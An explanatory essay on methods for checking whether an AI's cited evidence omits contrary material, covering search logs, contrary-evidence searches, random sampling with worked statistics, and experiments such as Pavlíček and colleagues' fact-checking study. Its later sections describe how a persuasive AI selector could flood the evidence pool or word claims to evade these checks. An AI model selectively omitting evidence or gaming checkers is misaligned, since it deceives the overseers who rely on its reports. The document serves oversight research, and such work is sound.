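A search log would show what the system found and left out, and guidelines for systematic reviews offer a model for one. *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen and Page, 2022) says reviewers should report their search strategy for every source, and preferably the number of records each source returned. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* also asks for the number of records at each stage, with those excluded by people counted separately from those excluded by software. In one example, reviewers found 1,333 records, screened 1,092 after removing duplicates, read 34 in full and included six. A reader can then ask about the 28 that the reviewers read and rejected.

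An AI system's log would list every query, its results, the pages the system opened and the pages it cited. Software should record these automatically, because a model's own account of its search may leave things out. The model could add why it did not cite each page that it opened but left out.

Counts can change a checker's conclusion considerably. In the ten-study example, learning that only four studies were favourable lowered confidence from 55% to 13%. But someone has to label each study as favourable or not, and if the system does this, the checker should verify some of its labels. The EQUATOR Network's *8. Selection Process* describes systematic reviews in which a second reviewer checks all excluded records or a random sample of the screened ones. A second person or model could do the same for pages the AI opened but did not cite.

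A log might show a checker evidence that the system saw but did not pass on. In the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, when the search agent could search all of Wikipedia, it came across the complete evidence for 98 claims but passed it on to the judge for only 85. Someone reading only the selected passages would not know that the agent had seen the missing evidence.

Logs are easy to record but take time to read. People who rarely open citations are unlikely to read a list of 200 search results, so logs may be more useful to raters, researchers and automated checks. Reporting standards do not guarantee good logs. *PRISMA2020* cites an assessment in which only half of the systematic reviews included a diagram of their selection process, and those diagrams were generally poor. A log also cannot list pages that no query returned, although the queries may show that the search was one-sided.

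### A required search for contrary evidence

The checker could refuse to accept a claim until someone has searched for evidence against it. *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* proposes this for high-stakes work. One AI would check that quotations are accurate. A more capable AI would look for evidence that corroborates or disproves the claim, and it would also have to quote that evidence exactly. Unlike a debater, the second AI would not have to argue for either side.

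The better a search is at finding contrary evidence, the more the checker learns when it finds none. Suppose the checker thinks there is a 50% chance that strong contrary evidence exists. If the search would find such evidence 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 17%. If it would find it only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 44%. To know how often the search would find such evidence, the checker needs to test the searcher on questions where the contrary evidence is already known.

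A search for contrary evidence can show that such evidence exists but not how common it is. Three contrary studies could be three out of four studies on the question or three out of 300. Similarly, under AS 1105, auditors who pick items because they look suspicious cannot project the results onto all the company's transactions. On a much-studied question, a determined search will find evidence against almost any claim, so checkers might reject true claims.

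### Random draws from the evidence pool

A checker can estimate how common contrary evidence is by drawing items at random from the evidence pool. Software assigns a number to every item and picks some at random, without the AI system's involvement. As in an audit sample, every item needs a chance of being picked.

Suppose the pool contains 10,000 passages. The checker reads 60 at random, and none goes against the claim. If a share p of all passages were contrary, the chance of this result would be about:

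chance that all 60 miss = (1 − p)⁶⁰

For p = 5%, the chance is 4.6%. The checker can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 5% of the passages are contrary. "95% confidence" means that if the true share were 5% or more, a sample this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. AS 2315 also uses 5% as an example of an error rate an auditor might tolerate when testing a company's controls.

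| Passages read, none contrary | Upper limit on the contrary share, at 95% confidence | Chance of finding one particular document among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30% |

A limit of 4.9% still allows almost 490 contrary passages in a pool of 10,000. If a single document decides the question, such as a notice retracting the main trial, a checker who draws 60 documents has only a 0.6% chance of finding it. The checker would have to read 9,500 documents for a 95% chance.

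Sampling therefore works for claims about most of the evidence, such as "most trials found a benefit". If such a claim is false, contrary evidence must be common. Even if only 20% of passages were contrary, 60 random draws would miss them all only about once in 650,000 attempts. Sampling is the wrong method for a claim that one document could overturn, such as "no trial has reported liver damage". The checker then needs a targeted search, or an opponent who knows the evidence and has a reason to produce the document.

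The checker can also combine the two methods. A model could screen all 10,000 passages and pass on any that seem contrary, while the checker reads a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the model missed. The checker could still miss a rare but decisive document if the model failed to recognise it.

Small pools of evidence are much easier to check. If four of ten studies favour the migraine drug and the AI shows three of those four, six of the remaining seven are unfavourable. A checker who reads any two of those seven will find at least one unfavourable study.

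### What can go wrong with a random sample?

The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every contrary passage. If the checker recognises only two in three, the limit after 60 apparently clean draws rises from 4.9% to 7.3%.

Some pages may also be unreadable. When documents are missing, auditors check whether treating the affected items as errors would change their conclusion. If four of the 60 pages won't open, the checker can count them as contrary, which raises the upper limit to about 15%. If that would change the decision, the checker needs to find out what those pages contain.

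A harder problem is that the system's queries determine what its search returns. If six of ten studies are unfavourable, a checker who draws three at random will see at least one of the six 97% of the time. If the search also returns 200 news articles about the favourable studies, three draws from the larger pool will include an unfavourable study only 8% of the time. Counting all reports of one study as a single item, as Cochrane does, would fix this example, but it would not help if the queries had missed the unfavourable studies. The checker would then need to draw from a source that the system's queries did not shape, such as a trial register or a second index.

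### Which procedures have been tested with people?

Several experiments have tested letting people do their own research, showing them evidence without a verdict, and using debate. None gave people a second index, a full search log or random draws from the pool of evidence.

| Procedure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Searching after seeing the AI's answer | Tested with people; it did not beat always agreeing with the AI |
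| Reading evidence without the AI's verdict | Tested with people; it helped beginners, but the selector was not trained to persuade |
| Hearing from an opposing AI | Tested with people, who usually judged better than after a one-sided argument |
| Fixing search rules in advance | Standard in systematic reviews; only a proposal here for AI claims |
| Using a second index | Medical researchers have measured how many references it adds, not whether it improves checkers' conclusions |
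| Reading a search log | Recommended for systematic reviews; only a proposal here for AI claims |
| Requiring a search for contrary evidence | Proposed as a job for a second AI |
| Drawing evidence at random | Routine in auditing; tested in image experiments with AI judges |

Auditors and systematic reviewers are trained and may spend weeks on a single job. Their procedures might help someone much less if they have only ten minutes and no knowledge of the subject, so developers should test a checking scheme on the kind of people who will use it.

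### Testing a scheme before relying on it

A useful test would compare at least three groups given the same amount of time. One group works without the AI, another sees the AI's claim and selected evidence, and the third also uses the new procedure. Including the first group lets researchers measure whether the AI helps at all. They should report results separately for claims the AI got right and claims it got wrong, because overall accuracy can hide over-reliance.

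The test should also include cases with known omissions. Cochrane reviews could supply these, since experts have already assembled the relevant trials. Researchers could prepare one display that leaves out the unfavourable trials and another that leaves out only redundant ones, without telling checkers which is which. They would then count how often checkers using the procedure find the missing unfavourable trials and how often they wrongly doubt the fair selection.

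Auditors make a similar distinction between incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection. AS 2315 treats incorrect rejection mainly as a loss of efficiency, because further work would ordinarily correct it. Incorrect acceptance can leave an error undetected. For AI answers, both error rates matter, because a checker with no time for further work might discard a true claim.

People can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for detecting this, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a group of expert subjects (law, surgery and Lojban). The datasets contain correct and flawed solutions, and experts have marked or described the error in most of the flawed ones. One set of programming cases contains arguments that correctly call a program right or wrong but misidentify the errors, so a test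 that scored only the verdict would count those arguments as correct.

Recchia and colleagues point out that we can be less confident an oversight method will work on new problems if we don't know which errors judges find. The flaws in their datasets are errors in reasoning, so researchers would need to add cases where the only flaw is an omitted source.

### Did the search fail, or the judgement?

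When a scheme gives a wrong answer, its designers need to know whether the evidence was missing or the judge misused it. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the evidence for 293 claims from the collection, through the search results and the passages selected for the judge, to the verdict. The judge was Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters.

The first tests used small collections built from evidence that human annotators had already identified. For 226 of the 228 claims with such evidence, a single search gave the judge all of it. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong. In 56 of those cases, the final verdict was wrong even though the judge had the complete evidence, so a better search would probably not have fixed them.

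One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The judge read a passage that refuted this and reasoned correctly, but gave the verdict "supported". Because no passage supported that verdict, an automatic rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Such rules were meant as safeguards, but on 100 real-world claims they reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65.

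The researchers then gave the same system full collections to search, including all of Wikipedia for the Wikipedia claims. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Almost all of the loss on the Wikipedia claims came from those that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The system got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collections but only 14 with the full one. The larger collection contained pages on the same subjects, and the judge treated them as decisive. Finding more evidence can therefore make a checker less accurate if the evidence is related to the claim but inconclusive.

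All the judges in this study were AI models, and people may react differently to extra evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues also used the 293 claims to develop the system, so its accuracy on new claims could differ. When they repeated one test with identical requests, 20 of the 293 verdicts changed. Anyone comparing two schemes should use new cases and run each scheme more than once, since a difference of a few points may be chance.

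### Testing against a selector that tries to persuade

A scheme that works with an ordinary search tool may fail once an AI learns to choose evidence that wins approval. Researchers can test this by having an AI select many sets of evidence for each claim and keeping the set that a model of the checker rates most convincing, much as Khan and colleagues chose their debaters' drafts.

Researchers testing these procedures should tell the selector which one the checker will use. The selector could then run queries that fill the pool with favourable articles if the checker draws passages at random, or word the claim so that an obvious search misses contrary evidence if the checker looks for it. The test should include wrong claims that the AI believes, because it may defend them better than wrong claims the researchers assign.

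Developers who use the checkers' verdicts to train the AI need to repeat the test afterwards, because training may leave mainly the omissions that the scheme misses.
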